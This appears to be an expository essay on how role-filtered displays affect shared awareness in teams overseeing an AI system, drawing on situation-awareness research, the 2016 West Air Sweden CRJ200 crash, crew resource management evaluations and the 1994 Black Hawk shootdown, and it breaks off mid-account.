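# Role-filtered views of an AI system and shared awareness in the team that oversees it

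## What it means for a team to share a picture of a system

An organisation that uses an AI system may have an oversight team, the people who jointly monitor the system in use and can question, correct or stop it. The team may include engineers, safety reviewers and the staff who deal with users. Each member may work from a role-filtered view, a display or summary that shows only what someone has judged relevant to that person's role. The team may or may not be able to notice a problem that no single view shows.

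Suppose a bank runs an assistant that answers customers' messages, and an update makes it skip an identity check whenever a customer mixes two languages. The engineer's view shows that response times have improved by a few per cent. The safety reviewer's view shows slightly fewer conversations with a failed check than last week. The support manager's view shows two complaints about account changes that the customers don't remember making, among four hundred about other things. The fault has left a trace in all three views, but each trace could have a harmless explanation. Someone who saw all three together would probably investigate the identity check.

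### Situation awareness, in one person and in a team

Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from research on pilots. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening in a system, what it means and what is likely to happen next. *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare* (Endsley and Jones, 1997), a report for the US Air Force, divides it into three levels: perceiving, understanding and projecting. For example, a pilot perceives several aircraft and recognises them as enemy fighters, understands that their arrangement is a known formation, and projects how they are likely to attack. A novice may perceive everything an expert does but fail to combine it into an understanding of the situation.

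For Endsley and Jones, awareness exists only in a person's mind, so a fact in a database does not count until someone has taken it in. Information can drop out on the way there: the sensors miss some of what happens, the interface presents part of what the sensors collected, and the person absorbs part of that. A role filter adds one more place for loss. (Other researchers attribute awareness to the whole system of people and tools, under the name of distributed situation awareness.)

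Team situation awareness is the degree to which every team member has the awareness their own job requires. If an aircraft's commander and co-pilot both need a fact and only the co-pilot knows it, the team's awareness is incomplete. Shared situation awareness is the degree to which members have the same understanding of the matters that more than one of them needs to know about, and it covers only those matters.

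A team can score well on team awareness and badly on shared awareness. Say that the bank's engineer and safety reviewer each need to know ten things, and that only one item is on both lists: which version of the assistant is live. The engineer knows that the new version went live at noon. The reviewer thinks the old one is still running. Between them they have nineteen of twenty items right, so by a simple count team awareness is high, yet they disagree on the only thing they have to agree on. The reviewer will put the afternoon's odd conversations down to the wrong version. (If both had all ten items right, they would of course agree on the common one too. The two measures come apart only when awareness is incomplete, which it nearly always is.)

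Agreement does not guarantee accuracy either. Two people may both be right, they may share the same mistake or make different ones, or only one may be right. Endsley and Jones consider the shared mistake the most dangerous case, because no disagreement prompts anyone to check. Their example is a two-person fighter crew who both believe they are on a safe path until an alarm warns of a mountain they did not expect. Role-filtered views make agreement harder to reach, but as long as they draw on separate sources, they also make it less likely that one bad reading will mislead everyone at once.

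### The four parts of Endsley and Jones's model

Endsley and Jones's account of how a team comes to share awareness has four parts: requirements, devices, mechanisms and processes. The National Academies' *Situation Awareness in Human-AI Teams* (2022), a chapter by a US expert committee, applies the same four parts to teams that include an AI system as a member.

Requirements are what team members must share. They include basic data about the system and about colleagues (who is tired, who has already acted), an understanding of how one person's actions affect another's work, and some forecast of what colleagues will do next. Endsley and Jones argue against sharing every detail of every job, because people would have to search through the noise for what they need.

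Team members share a picture of a system through communication, shared displays and a shared environment. People tend to overlook the environment until it is gone. A passenger in a car can see the road and the driver's face and stops talking when the traffic turns dangerous, while a caller on the phone keeps talking. Pilots judge each other's stress from voices on the radio, and Endsley and Jones warn that replacing the radio with a text link could remove that cue. An oversight team spread over several offices has no common environment, so it depends on its displays and messages.

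Endsley and Jones use "mechanisms" to mean mainly shared mental models. A mental model is a person's internal picture of how something works, and it shapes how that person interprets data. People with similar models may draw the same conclusion from a graph without speaking, while people with different models can draw different ones. It is less clear how similar the models need to be. Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas suggest in *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness* that members don't need to know how each other's equipment works, provided they know what a colleague needs from them and when. A pilot need not understand the radar that the flight officer operates, but should recognise when it cannot supply a crucial piece of flight information, so that the pilot can pass that information on. They cite a 1952 study of B-29 bomber crews in which crews whose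 members knew more about each other's duties tended to have better ratings, but they count this correlation only as indirect support. Endsley and Jones also cite an objection from a 1993 paper by Duffy, that there is little point in having several people on a team if they all think alike.

Processes are the team's habits of exchange. Endsley and Jones describe a 1996 exercise in which the organisers gave each team member slightly different instructions, some of which held information that would have helped the team avoid traps built into the task. The better teams stopped at each step to check whether everyone had the same picture. In the weaker teams, people kept contradictory information to themselves, or one member with a firm but wrong idea persuaded the others. Teams that had watched a video walk-through beforehand did very well while events followed the video, but fell into the traps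 far more often when events did not. The observers compared teams after the fact, so the exercise cannot prove that checking caused the success, but the result with the video suggests that shared expectations can mislead a team.

### Common ground

Suppose now that the engineer and the reviewer both find out that the identity check is failing. They may still handle it badly, because each may assume that the other has not heard or is already fixing it. They lack common ground, which is what the members of a group know and know that the others know.

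The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the difference with Ken and Maggy, who want to meet at the British Museum at noon. Each must expect to be there, but must also assume that the other expects to be there and that they both assume this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* gives the example of a class in which every student knows that the teacher will be late, but each may think she is the only student who knows. When one student says it aloud, nobody learns anything new about the teacher, but from then on they all know that they all know.

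Written out in full, common ground has no end: everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In a group of n people the first four steps alone contain n + n² + n³ + n⁴ separate statements about who knows what, which makes 30 for two people and 11,110 for ten. Nobody could check them all. The philosopher David Lewis gave a finite version in 1969. A fact is common ground if there is some basis for it, such as a spoken agreement or a public event, that meets three conditions:

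- everyone has the information that the basis holds;
- the basis indicates to everyone that everyone has this information;
- the basis indicates the fact itself to everyone.

A warning meets all three conditions when it appears on a wall screen in a room where colleagues can see each other look up at it. If the same warning appears on three private screens, all three people learn that the check is failing, but nothing on any screen indicates that the others have the warning too, so the middle condition is not met. Role-filtered views have this weakness even when their contents happen to be identical.

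A shared screen also does not ensure that a team keeps a shared picture of the system. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) describes common ground as a process of testing, updating and repairing what people understand of each other. In its opening example, a senior anaesthetist returns to an operating theatre, looks at the monitors and remarks that the patient's heart is fast. The resident answers that fast is better than slow. The heart rate had dropped while the senior doctor was out, and the resident's treatment had overshot. Both doctors could see the same monitors, but the senior doctor had missed the drop and the treatment that explained the reading.

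*The Mutual Knowledge Problem and Its Consequences for Dispersed Collaboration* (Cramton, 2001) describes people who wrongly believed they had common ground. Cramton studied thirteen teams of six graduate students, with each team spread across three universities and given seven weeks to plan an internet business. She used 1,649 emails to work out who had received what. One student, Paul, accidentally left his teammate Don off his mailing list. Paul thought he had sent six detailed messages to the whole team, but Don received none of them and had every reason to think Paul was idle. When Don proposed a chat room without mentioning the one Paul had already suggested, Paul took this as a sign of resentment. He still described the episode as a power struggle after he found the mistake in his mailing list. Cramton had no comparison group of teams working in one place, so her study cannot measure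 how much distance contributed to such misunderstandings.

She connects such cases with experiments by the communication researcher Rolv Blakar, who gave pairs of family members maps of a city and asked one to describe a route to the other. The maps secretly differed, so the task was impossible. Some people blamed themselves or their partner for explaining badly. Others began to doubt the maps, and Blakar's group concluded that such doubts tend to resolve these conflicts better. Members of an oversight team who misunderstand each other are in much the same position, and can ask early on whether their screens show the same information.

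### How two views can differ

*WYSIWIS Revised* (Stefik, Bobrow and colleagues, 1987) describes group software for a meeting room at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where two to six people each had a computer. The designers started from the principle "What You See Is What I See", under which everyone's screen was identical. This proved too rigid. Everybody's moving cursors were distracting, and a window that one person had closed reappeared whenever someone else changed its contents. The designers therefore let screens differ in what they showed, when, to whom and in what form. But differences that people did not know about also caused trouble. When windows were in different places on different screens, one person's pointer could land on the wrong part of a colleague's display.

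The prominence of information also belongs on this list. In one of Cramton's emails, a student asked for a change to the team's web page in a postscript to a four-paragraph message, and the recipient later insisted that he had never heard of the request. Order matters too. Endsley and Jones cite a study of Patriot air-defence officers whose decisions to engage a target varied as much as five-fold with the order in which they received the same information. People who monitor a machine can also differ in whether their views of it are working.

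| Views differ in | Example from the bank | What a colleague may wrongly assume |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Only the support manager sees complaints | "If there were complaints, I would know" |
| Timing | The engineer's figures are live, the reviewer's are from last night | "We are looking at the same moment" |
| Level of detail | The engineer has an average, the reviewer has single conversations | "The average is fine, so the cases are fine" |
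| Default prominence | An item tops one page and sits behind a tab on another | "She has it on her screen, so she has noticed it" |
| Whether the view is working | The reviewer's feed stopped an hour ago | "No new flags, so nothing is wrong" |

A broken view is the hardest of these for its user to detect, since a dead feed and a quiet system can look alike. Cramton found the same ambiguity in the teams she studied, where silence meant at different times that a person agreed, strongly disagreed, was on holiday, had a technical problem, or had never noticed the question.

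### Filters, summaries and the reasons for them

A fixed rule and a language model can both reduce what a person has to read, but they affect common ground differently. A rule might show the reviewer every conversation with a risk score above 0.8. Anyone on the team can read that rule, run it on last week's data and list what it left out, so the engineer can work out what the reviewer has not seen. A language model that writes separate morning summaries for the engineer and the reviewer gives the team no rule for making such a list. It selects items as it writes, and a small change in the input or instructions can change which ones it includes. It may also give an interpretation where a rule would have passed on the data, leaving the reader without the data needed to check it.

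However, a rule catches only what its author foresaw, and probably nobody at the bank foresaw trouble with mixed-language messages. A model that reads every conversation might include them in its summaries. Colleagues can also recover some common ground if the team stores all the summaries where everyone can read them, with links to the underlying records.

Workload is the clearest reason to filter information. During the 1991 Gulf War, the command centre had equipment to handle over 700,000 phone calls and 152,000 messages a day, which Endsley and Jones judge was already more than people could sort through. They also cite a review of airline accident reports that attributed 31% of the accidents involving pilot error to lapses of attention while taking in data.

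Expertise is another reason, because the same data mean different things in different jobs. The National Academies give the example of weather, which matters to an air planner because it affects flights and to an army officer because it affects troops and supply vehicles. Unlike a copy of the raw data, a view made for a role can show its reader what the data mean for that job.

Privacy and security also limit what a team can share. The National Academies point out that team members may hold different security clearances. An engineer who tracks response times doesn't need to read the personal details in customers' conversations, and a list of working ways around a system's safeguards is safer if few people can read it.

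It is still difficult to judge in advance what will be relevant. In another of Endsley and Jones's examples, a pilot who is dodging a missile may neglect altitude, which is clutter for that task, and fly into the ground. They conclude that a display has to serve the goals a person has now, may later have and ought to be worrying about. The National Academies recommend displays fitted to each role, with filters that people can switch on and off to see what a colleague is looking at and how the colleague interprets it. But people need a reason to use the filters. At the bank, response times are good, failed checks are down and two complaints in four hundred are nothing unusual, so none of the three has a reason to look at anyone else's screen.

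## The 2016 West Air Sweden crash and what crew training expects of pilots

At the bank, staff would have to open a colleague's page to learn that the three views differ. Two pilots flying mail over northern Sweden in January 2016 could compare their displays more easily, because they sat side by side and each could see the other's main display without turning his head. One display showed a steep climb and the other nearly level flight. As far as anyone can tell from the cockpit recording, neither pilot recognised the difference in the 80 seconds before the aircraft hit the ground.

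The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority (SHK) reconstructed the flight almost second by second. Its report, *Accident in Oajevágge, Norrbotten County, Sweden on 8 January 2016* (2016), also explains why the aircraft's warning of a mismatch between the displays disappeared within seconds.

### One faulty unit and three instruments

Flight 294, a CRJ200 jet, left Oslo for Tromsø at 23:09 on 7 January. The captain had 3,365 flying hours and the co-pilot 3,232. They had already flown two legs together that evening, and on the cockpit recording they chat easily, with no sign of a language problem. At 33,000 feet the autopilot was on. The captain was the pilot flying and was going through the plan for the approach to Tromsø.

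There was no moon. An SHK investigator who rode along on the same route a month later could see a faint horizon with the cockpit lights dimmed, but not with them turned up for reading charts. The pilots therefore depended on instruments to know their attitude, meaning how far the nose points up or down (pitch) and how far the wings tilt (roll).

The pilots had three attitude indicators. The captain's display got its data from an inertial reference unit, a box of gyroscopes and accelerometers that calculates the aircraft's angles. The co-pilot's display got its data from a second unit. A small standby indicator worked independently of both units.

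At 00:19:20 the captain's unit began to indicate falsely that the nose was rising. The unit tests itself continuously, but the false values passed the test. If they had failed, the captain's display would have replaced the attitude picture with a red flag. Nobody has found out what went wrong inside the unit. Its memory was not found in the wreckage, and the manufacturer could not reproduce the fault in the laboratory.

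The flight recorder took its attitude data from the same faulty unit as the captain's display, so investigators have good evidence of what the captain saw. They had to calculate what the co-pilot saw from the aircraft's speed, altitude and control movements. The calculation fits the other recorded data well for the first 23 seconds and becomes unreliable after that. SHK also assumed that the co-pilot's display and the standby indicator were working normally.

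### From the first false reading to the ground

Two seconds after the first false reading, the captain's display showed the nose 15 degrees up, and he exclaimed "What". About a second later the autopilot disconnected, probably because the two units were producing different commands. This set off an alarm that lasted 18 seconds. At about the same time, the elevators, the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose, moved to push the nose down. SHK infers from the switches in use that the captain was at the controls. The aircraft had stayed level until he pushed the nose down.

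The table follows the two displays from there. Some of its figures come from *Instrument Failure, Stress, and Spatial Disorientation Leading to a Fatal Crash* (2017), in which Tribukait and Eiken, physiologists who had advised SHK during the investigation, published their own analysis.

| Seconds | Captain's display | Co-pilot's display (calculated) | Warning that the displays disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
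| 2 | 15° nose-up | About level | Flashing on both |
| 4 to 5 | 30° nose-up, red arrows pointing down | Still close to level | Gone from the captain's |
| 13 | 50° nose-up, red arrows pointing down | 20° nose-down, red arrows pointing up | Gone from both |
| 20 | 75° nose-up, tilted 25° right | 35° nose-down, tilted 10° left | Gone from both |
| 23 | 80° nose-up, tilted 110° right | 40° nose-down, tilted 105° left | Gone from both |

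(The calculated angles are rough. For the thirteenth second, Tribukait and Eiken have the nose only 10 degrees down.)

The captain's push put the aircraft into a dive, but the false reading kept climbing. For about ten seconds both pilots were weightless or pushed up against their straps, at worst with a force roughly equal to their body weight, while loose objects, probably manuals, hit the ceiling. The co-pilot's first recorded word, an exclamation, came after nine seconds. After thirteen he said "Come up", the first instruction from either pilot. Two seconds later the captain said "Come on, help me, help me, help me" while the co-pilot told him to turn right. At seventeen seconds the aircraft passed its maximum operating speed, and another alarm began.

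At twenty seconds the faulty unit also began to indicate a roll to the right. The captain countered by rolling hard to the left, and the aircraft, whose wings had been nearly level, banked past the vertical. The co-pilot was calling "Turn left", which fit the false roll the captain was seeing but was wrong for the aircraft's actual position. Tribukait and Eiken can only suggest reasons for the call. The jolting may have made the co-pilot's display hard to read, a feeling of being upside down may have lingered, and pilots surprised by a roll sometimes correct it in the wrong direction. They also suspect that the call strengthened the captain's urge to roll left. If so, the pilots briefly agreed on an action that made things worse.

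By then the aircraft was flying faster than its makers had data for, and SHK judged there was little chance of recovery. The recording continues for most of another minute. The co-pilot made a distress call without pressing the transmit switch, then repeated it successfully. After 54 seconds the captain said they needed to climb, and the co-pilot agreed. Then the co-pilot said "Turn left, turn left" and the captain answered "No, continue right, continue".

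Tribukait and Eiken trace this argument to the pilots' displays. The co-pilot's probably showed a right turn, while the captain's showed the aircraft coming back from an extreme tilt to the left. Each man's directions made sense for what his own display showed, much like those of Blakar's subjects, who didn't know their maps differed. A few seconds later the captain's display happened to show level pitch and roll, and the elevators went back to neutral. After more than a minute, the captain was apparently still flying by the broken instrument.

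The aircraft was upside down when it hit the floor of an uninhabited valley. SHK gives the duration as 80 seconds, but counts from the first false reading in one place and from the first loss of height in another. Tribukait and Eiken put the impact at 77 seconds, when the voice recording also stops.

### How the warning came to disappear

The aircraft had a comparator, a function that continuously compared the pitch, roll, heading, altitude and airspeed on the two main displays and warned when they disagreed. If pitch or roll differed by more than 4 degrees, a small amber label, PIT or ROL, began flashing on both displays after 0.7 seconds. It flashed for five seconds, then stayed on steadily for as long as the difference lasted. A little over a second after the label first appeared, a message came up on a central screen with a chime.

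The displays also had a decluttering rule. When the indicated pitch exceeded 30 degrees up or 20 degrees down, or the roll exceeded 65 degrees, the display removed everything its designers considered secondary and added large red arrows pointing the way back to normal flight. This makes sense for a pilot whose aircraft really is at an extreme angle and who needs a few facts quickly. But the designers had classed the comparator's labels as secondary, so they disappeared too.

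The false pitch rose by about 6 degrees a second. The two displays were more than 4 degrees apart within the first second, so the label would have appeared after about a second and a half. The reading passed 30 degrees just before the fifth second and the label disappeared, which left the captain a little over three seconds to see it. SHK estimates that it flashed four times at most. In that time he also had to take in a rapidly rising nose, an autopilot failure and a set of red arrows. The chime that should have drawn his attention to the label came late because the autopilot's alarm had priority.

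By the same rules, the co-pilot's display should have kept its label until his own pitch reading passed 20 degrees nose-down, at about the thirteenth second. The label would have been on his display for about eleven seconds, but he was weightless or hanging in his straps for about half of that time, and nobody knows whether he saw it.

The decluttering rule was flawed because it relied on the pitch reading that was in doubt, so the false angle triggered the removal of the only warning that it might be false. The warning disappeared within seconds because the error was very large, whereas a small error would have left it in place indefinitely. SHK argues that the system cannot determine which display is right when the two disagree, and so should not declutter automatically in that situation.

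Both pilots had practised the procedure for a comparator warning in a simulator, where the false pitch drifted by 8 degrees a minute, 45 times more slowly than on flight 294. At that rate, a crew would have had around three minutes between the warning and the decluttering. Unlike the aircraft, the simulator left the comparator's labels on after decluttering, so a pilot trained in it could reasonably conclude that a display without a label agreed with the other pilot's. The operator's manuals did not mention decluttering or the red arrows, and SHK found no manual from any source that mentioned the removal of the labels.

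In its *Reply to Safety Recommendation SWED-2016-005*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) quotes new guidance for large aeroplanes that decluttering should not remove comparison alerts while the reading they refer to is still displayed. EASA proposed the change in January 2020, four years after the crash. It also found a similar design in three older models of Dassault Falcon business jet, but decided that modifying them would be impractical because their displays were nearly obsolete. Their operators were to get a notice about the problem instead.

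### Whether the pilots had time to form one picture

SHK concluded that the pilots probably perceived the situation differently because their displays differed, and that they needed to communicate to reach a shared understanding. For the first twelve seconds they exchanged only exclamations. SHK describes them as "communicatively isolated" and attributes this to a lack of prepared phrases rather than to deference to the captain, since the two had talked openly until then. The operator prescribed phrases for emergencies, but none for an autopilot that disconnects itself or for a comparator warning. The only instruction in its manuals for a comparator warning was that whoever first noticed the caution light should reset it.

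SHK therefore recommended a system of standard first calls for the whole industry. Under its proposal, a pilot who sees the pitch reading rise says "Nose high" and the other pilot confirms it. If the other pilot does not confirm it, they compare their attitude indicators. On flight 294, the captain would have said "Nose high", and the co-pilot would have seen level flight on his own display and been unable to confirm the call. Some manufacturers and airlines already had such calls, but the Flight Safety Foundation describes them as rare for abnormal situations short of an emergency.

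This might have worked in the time available. The captain reacted after two seconds and pushed after three. If he had spoken at once, and the co-pilot had needed two or three seconds to look, understand and reply, the answer would have come at about the fifth second, when the aircraft was just starting to descend and the captain could still have stopped pushing. If it had come a few seconds later, he would have had to hear it over several alarms while hanging in his straps.

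Tribukait and Eiken think the pilots had only one other opportunity to reflect, during the two seconds or so between the return of near-normal weight at the eighteenth second and the onset of the false roll at the twentieth. They describe both men as severely incapacitated by stress and disorientation. Acute stress weakens the part of the brain that holds back habitual responses, and it can narrow a pilot's attention to a single instrument. Tiredness may also have contributed. The captain was on his fifth consecutive evening or night shift and the co-pilot on his fourth, but SHK had no information on how much they had slept and drew no conclusion.

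The pilots also could not tell by feel which display was right. When an aircraft climbs at constant power and slows down, the pilot does not feel it tilt backwards, so the absence of that feeling gave the captain no reason to doubt his display. When he pushed the nose down and the aircraft sped up, he could not feel the forward tilt either.

The captain did have other evidence. His altitude and airspeed were steady while the pitch reading rose sharply, which does not fit a real climb that steep. In *Polar opposites*, a commentary for pilots, Park recommends suspecting the gyroscopes when the attitude is extreme but speed and altitude are steady. That is good advice if the pilot has ten seconds to apply it. Park also suggests that if the co-pilot had been flying, he would have seen a normal picture with a small amber label and would probably have asked the captain about it. This seems moderately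 plausible at best, because the autopilot would still have disconnected with a loud alarm, but it does show how much depended on which pilot had the faulty display.

SHK and the two physiologists emphasise different factors. SHK lists the lack of an effective communication system as a contributing factor, along with poor guidance from the instruments and the violent first manoeuvre. Tribukait and Eiken point out that SHK discussed disorientation at length but did not name it among the causes. Both explanations fit the timeline. Communication could probably have prevented the dive or stopped it early, but once the dive had developed, disorientation made useful communication very unlikely. The pilots would have had to make a standard call by reflex in the first few seconds. SHK bases its case for such calls on its reading of this one flight, not on trials with startled crews, so it is uncertain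 how often a drilled call would prevail over a drilled push on the controls.

### The accidents that led to crew resource management

By 2016, airlines had been working on cockpit communication for more than thirty years. Crew resource management (CRM) training teaches crews to speak up, cross-check and use all the information they have. It grew out of a series of accidents in the 1970s in which little or nothing was wrong with the aircraft.

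In December 1972 the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet near Miami became absorbed in a landing-gear light that had not come on. Nobody noticed that the autopilot was no longer holding altitude, and the aircraft descended into the Everglades, killing 101 people. In March 1977 a KLM captain at Tenerife began his take-off in fog while a Pan Am jet was still on the runway. His flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft was clear, and the captain said that it was. The two jets collided, killing 583 people. In December 1978 a United Airlines crew circled near Portland, Oregon, to deal with a landing-gear problem until they ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. The other crew members had mentioned the fuel, but not forcefully enough to change the captain's plan.

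After the Portland crash, US investigators recommended that airlines teach captains to involve their crews and teach other crew members to be assertive. NASA held a workshop on the subject in 1979, and United began the first full airline programme in 1981. The training was first called "cockpit resource management", and "cockpit" became "crew" as it spread to cabin staff and others.

One of the main techniques is the callout, a short, fixed phrase that a pilot says at a set moment, often with a required reply, such as "I have control" and "You have control". In a cross-check, a pilot compares a reading or an action with an independent source, for instance by comparing one altimeter with the one on the other side. In a briefing, the crew agree beforehand on what should happen, who will do what and what would make them change the plan. The pilots of flight 294 were in the middle of a briefing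 when the unit failed.

Graded assertiveness is a series of steps a junior person can use to raise a concern. One common version starts with a question, moves to a statement of concern and then a direct challenge, and ends with taking over. In the Portland case, it might have started with "How much fuel will we have left when we land?" and ended with insisting on landing at once. The steps suit a problem that develops over many minutes. At three or four seconds a step, the co-pilot of flight 294 would have reached the last one around when the aircraft exceeded its speed limit.

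### What evaluations of CRM have found

Researchers usually assess CRM training on four levels: whether people liked it, what they learned, whether they behave differently, and whether the organisation has better results, such as fewer accidents. The evidence gets thinner towards the last level.

O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues (2008), in *Crew Resource Management Training Effectiveness*, pooled sixteen evaluations. Participants rated the training at about 4 out of 5. It had large effects on their attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on their knowledge. By the usual convention, a large effect is at least 0.8 standard deviations, which would put the average trained person ahead of about 79% of untrained people. A medium effect is about 0.5, which would put that person ahead of about 69%. These are substantial gains for a training course, although sixteen studies is not many for a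 method used worldwide.

The effect of crew resource management (CRM) training on accident rates is less clear. *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006), a review of 28 published evaluations from aviation, medicine, offshore oil and other fields, started from the premise that the true impact of CRM had yet to be determined, even in aviation. Other industries have adopted the training anyway. *A Meta-Analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training* (O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh, 2014) notes that hospitals in particular have increasingly adopted it.

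Serious accidents are rare, which makes it hard to measure whether CRM training prevents them. An airline that operates 100,000 flights a year and has one serious accident per million flights should expect one accident in ten years, and it has a 37% chance of getting through a given decade without any. If CRM halved the risk, that chance would rise to 61%. A decade without an accident would therefore be very weak evidence that the training worked. Pooling many airlines gives more accidents to count, but aircraft, simulators and ground-warning systems all improved as CRM spread, and once regulators require the training, few untrained crews are left to compare.

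CRM clearly changes how people behave in the settings where researchers have measured it, and it probably prevents some accidents, but nobody can reliably estimate how many. The captain of flight 294 had passed a CRM course with his airline. One crash cannot show that the training doesn't work, but this one did show a type of problem that the accidents of the 1970s had not.

### When neither person knows that the displays differ

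At Tenerife and Portland, someone in the cockpit was worried, and the crew failed to make use of that worry. CRM addresses this problem well by encouraging the person to speak and the captain to listen. On flight 294, no one had such a worry at first. Suppose the co-pilot glanced at his display in the first three seconds and saw level flight, as he expected. He had every reason to think the captain could see it too. Saying "We are level" would have been more useful than anything else anyone could have said, but it would have seemed too obvious to mention.

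Graded assertiveness does not help with this, because a person must suspect a problem before taking the first step. Callouts and routine cross-checks can help, because pilots make them after a set event or at set times. A pilot who must say "Nose high" whenever the pitch reading rises sharply will say it whether or not he suspects his instrument. The other pilot then learns what the first display shows, and either of them can notice that the second display differs. In a briefing, the pilots can agree that if the autopilot disconnects, both will say what they see before either makes a large correction.

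What pilots say matters as much as whether they speak. In the words that investigators could make out, neither pilot read out the aircraft's attitude. The captain asked for help, and both pilots gave instructions ("Come up", "Turn left") without the readings behind them. When the co-pilot called "Turn left" at the twentieth second, the captain could take it as confirmation of his false picture. "I have the nose 35 degrees down" would have contradicted that picture outright. They later argued about left and right, again without stating their readings. Two people can keep up such an argument for a long time if each assumes that the other is looking at the same thing and misjudging it.

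Reading values aloud takes time, though, so a crew can do it for only a few quantities. A comparator can check many quantities continuously, even when nobody suspects a problem, and startle does not affect it. It cannot identify which source is wrong, so people still need a third source and a habit of looking at it. Flight 294 had both a comparator and a standby indicator, but the decluttering rule removed the comparator's warning, and neither pilot mentioned the standby indicator.

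Showing both pilots the same picture would have helped only if it came from a working inertial unit. The aircraft had a switch that could make both displays draw on a single unit. With both on the co-pilot's unit, the captain would have seen level flight and had no reason to push the nose down. If both had been on the captain's unit when it failed, both pilots would have seen the nose rise to 30 degrees, and the comparator would have found no difference between the displays. The captain would have said "Nose high", and the co-pilot would have looked at his own display and confirmed it. They would have communicated well and agreed on a false reading, with only the standby indicator and the steady speed and altitude to correct them.

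The difference between the displays misled the crew, but it was also strong evidence of the fault, and the best they had. The aircraft's manufacturer expected fewer than 5.7 undetected failures per million flight hours from each unit. If failures of the two units are independent, both would fail in the same hour only about once in 30 billion hours, so a disagreement almost always means that one unit is wrong and the other is right. Independence is a generous assumption for two units of the same make, but the calculation shows why the sources were worth keeping separate until somebody knew which one to trust. After that, the crew could safely have used the switch to give both pilots the same picture. An oversight team whose views all come from one log is like a crew that has already switched both displays to one unit, and its members will confirm each other's readings whether the log is right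 or wrong.

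## The 1994 Black Hawk shootdown and the screens of one radar crew

On 14 April 1994, the crew of a US Air Force radar aircraft had about eighteen minutes to compare their displays, whereas the pilots of flight 294 had a few seconds. Two US Army Black Hawk helicopters had just faded from the crew's screens over northern Iraq, and two US Air Force F-15 fighters were heading into the same airspace. The fighter pilots mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters and shot both down, killing all 26 people on board. The radar crew was responsible for both flights, but nobody on it told the fighter pilots that friendly helicopters were in the area. According to TWZ's *Tragic friendly fire incidents are nothing new in modern air warfare*, no friendly-fire incident involving US military aircraft has killed more people since the Cold War.

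An Air Force accident board investigated the shootdown. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, then reviewed the board's work in *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997). Both had to rely partly on testimony from people who faced possible prosecution, and some of that testimony changed over time.

### The crew's jobs

Since 1991 a coalition had kept Iraqi aircraft out of the airspace north of the 36th parallel, to protect Kurdish refugees. The radar aircraft, an AWACS, was a converted Boeing 707 with a radar dome on top and fourteen consoles inside. It circled just over the border in Turkey. Leveson, a safety engineer, describes its mission crew of about nineteen in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). Four of the posts matter most here:

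- The en route controller handled friendly aircraft on their way to and from the no-fly zone.
- The no-fly-zone controller handled friendly aircraft inside the zone and warned them of threats.
- The surveillance officer ran the section that detected and tracked unidentified aircraft.
- The senior director supervised the controllers and coordinated their work with the surveillance section's.

A command officer sitting next to the senior director represented the air commanders on the ground and could order fighters to break off an attack.

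Friendly aircraft carried transponders, which answer an electronic query with a code. That day, one of the codes was 42 outside the zone and 52 inside it.

### How the helicopters disappeared from the screens

The Black Hawks entered the zone at 09:21 and landed three minutes later at Zakhu, a village just inside Iraq. Their signals faded from the screens, as normally happened when a helicopter landed. At 09:54 the pilots called the en route controller to say they were flying from "Whiskey" to "Lima". Lima was the city of Irbil, about an hour's flight away and deep in the zone. The en route controller did not know what the name stood for and did not look it up. He expected the helicopters to stay near the border.

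The crew had two markers for the helicopters. The en route controller attached the label EE01 to their track by hand. An H, for helicopter, appeared automatically on the senior director's screen whenever the radar aircraft picked up their code, 42. The pilots should have changed to 52 inside the zone, but Black Hawk pilots told GAO that they routinely kept 42 and that nobody had ever corrected them. Someone had evidently set up the senior director's screen to show the H for 42, so it would presumably not have appeared if the pilots had followed the rule.

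Shortly after 10:10 the helicopters flew into a valley between steep mountains, their signals faded again, and the H disappeared. The computer kept moving their track at its last known speed and direction, so the map showed a moving symbol with no signal under it.

The surveillance officer noticed this and placed an attention arrow on the senior director's screen, pointing to the helicopters' last known position. A light also began to blink on the senior director's console. The senior director did not respond, and after 60 seconds the system removed both the arrow and the light. The surveillance officer then adjusted the radar to pick up slower objects. This was a sensible way to look for the two helicopters, but it did not alert anyone else that they were missing.

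An arrow marks a place but doesn't explain what is odd about it. When this one expired, the surveillance officer could not tell whether the senior director had looked and been satisfied or had never seen it, so they had no shared understanding of whether a question was still open. The comparator's label on flight 294 had also disappeared while the reason for it remained. But unlike those pilots, who were fighting for control of the aircraft, the radar crew had plenty of time to use their internal radio net.

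At about 10:15 the lead F-15 pilot checked in with the command officer, who answered "negative words", meaning nothing had changed since the morning briefing. The fighters entered the zone at 10:20. A minute later the en route controller removed the helicopters' last symbol.

At his court martial, which acquitted him of dereliction of duty, the senior director gave two reasons for the decision to drop the symbol, according to Leveson, Allen and Storey's *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* (2002). The symbol no longer had a signal attached, so the crew assumed that the helicopters had landed. The crew also did not want to send a false picture to commanders on the ground, who received a copy of it in real time over a data link. Nobody knew where or when the helicopters had landed, so any position would have been a guess, and dropping the symbol seemed to him "the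 most accurate thing" to do.

The first reason is understandable, since the signals had faded in the same way at Zakhu less than an hour earlier. But the helicopters were only about eighteen minutes into an hour's flight, as anyone who looked up "Lima" could have worked out. (After the accident the en route controller found the list of code names in the surveillance section, at the back of the aircraft.)

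The second reason rests on a good principle, that a display should not show a position nobody knows. But the commanders, and the crew themselves, could read an empty patch of map as having no friendly aircraft in it. The crew knew that two helicopters were somewhere in the zone, but not where. A moving symbol and a blank both misrepresented that, while a symbol marked "last seen here at 10:12" would have been accurate.

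### The eight minutes before the missiles

At 10:22 the lead pilot reported a low, slow radar contact 40 nautical miles ahead. The crew replied "Clean there", meaning they had nothing on radar at that spot. Three minutes later, at about 20 miles, he reported the contact again. This time the crew replied "Hits there", which confirmed that something was there but did not identify whose it was.

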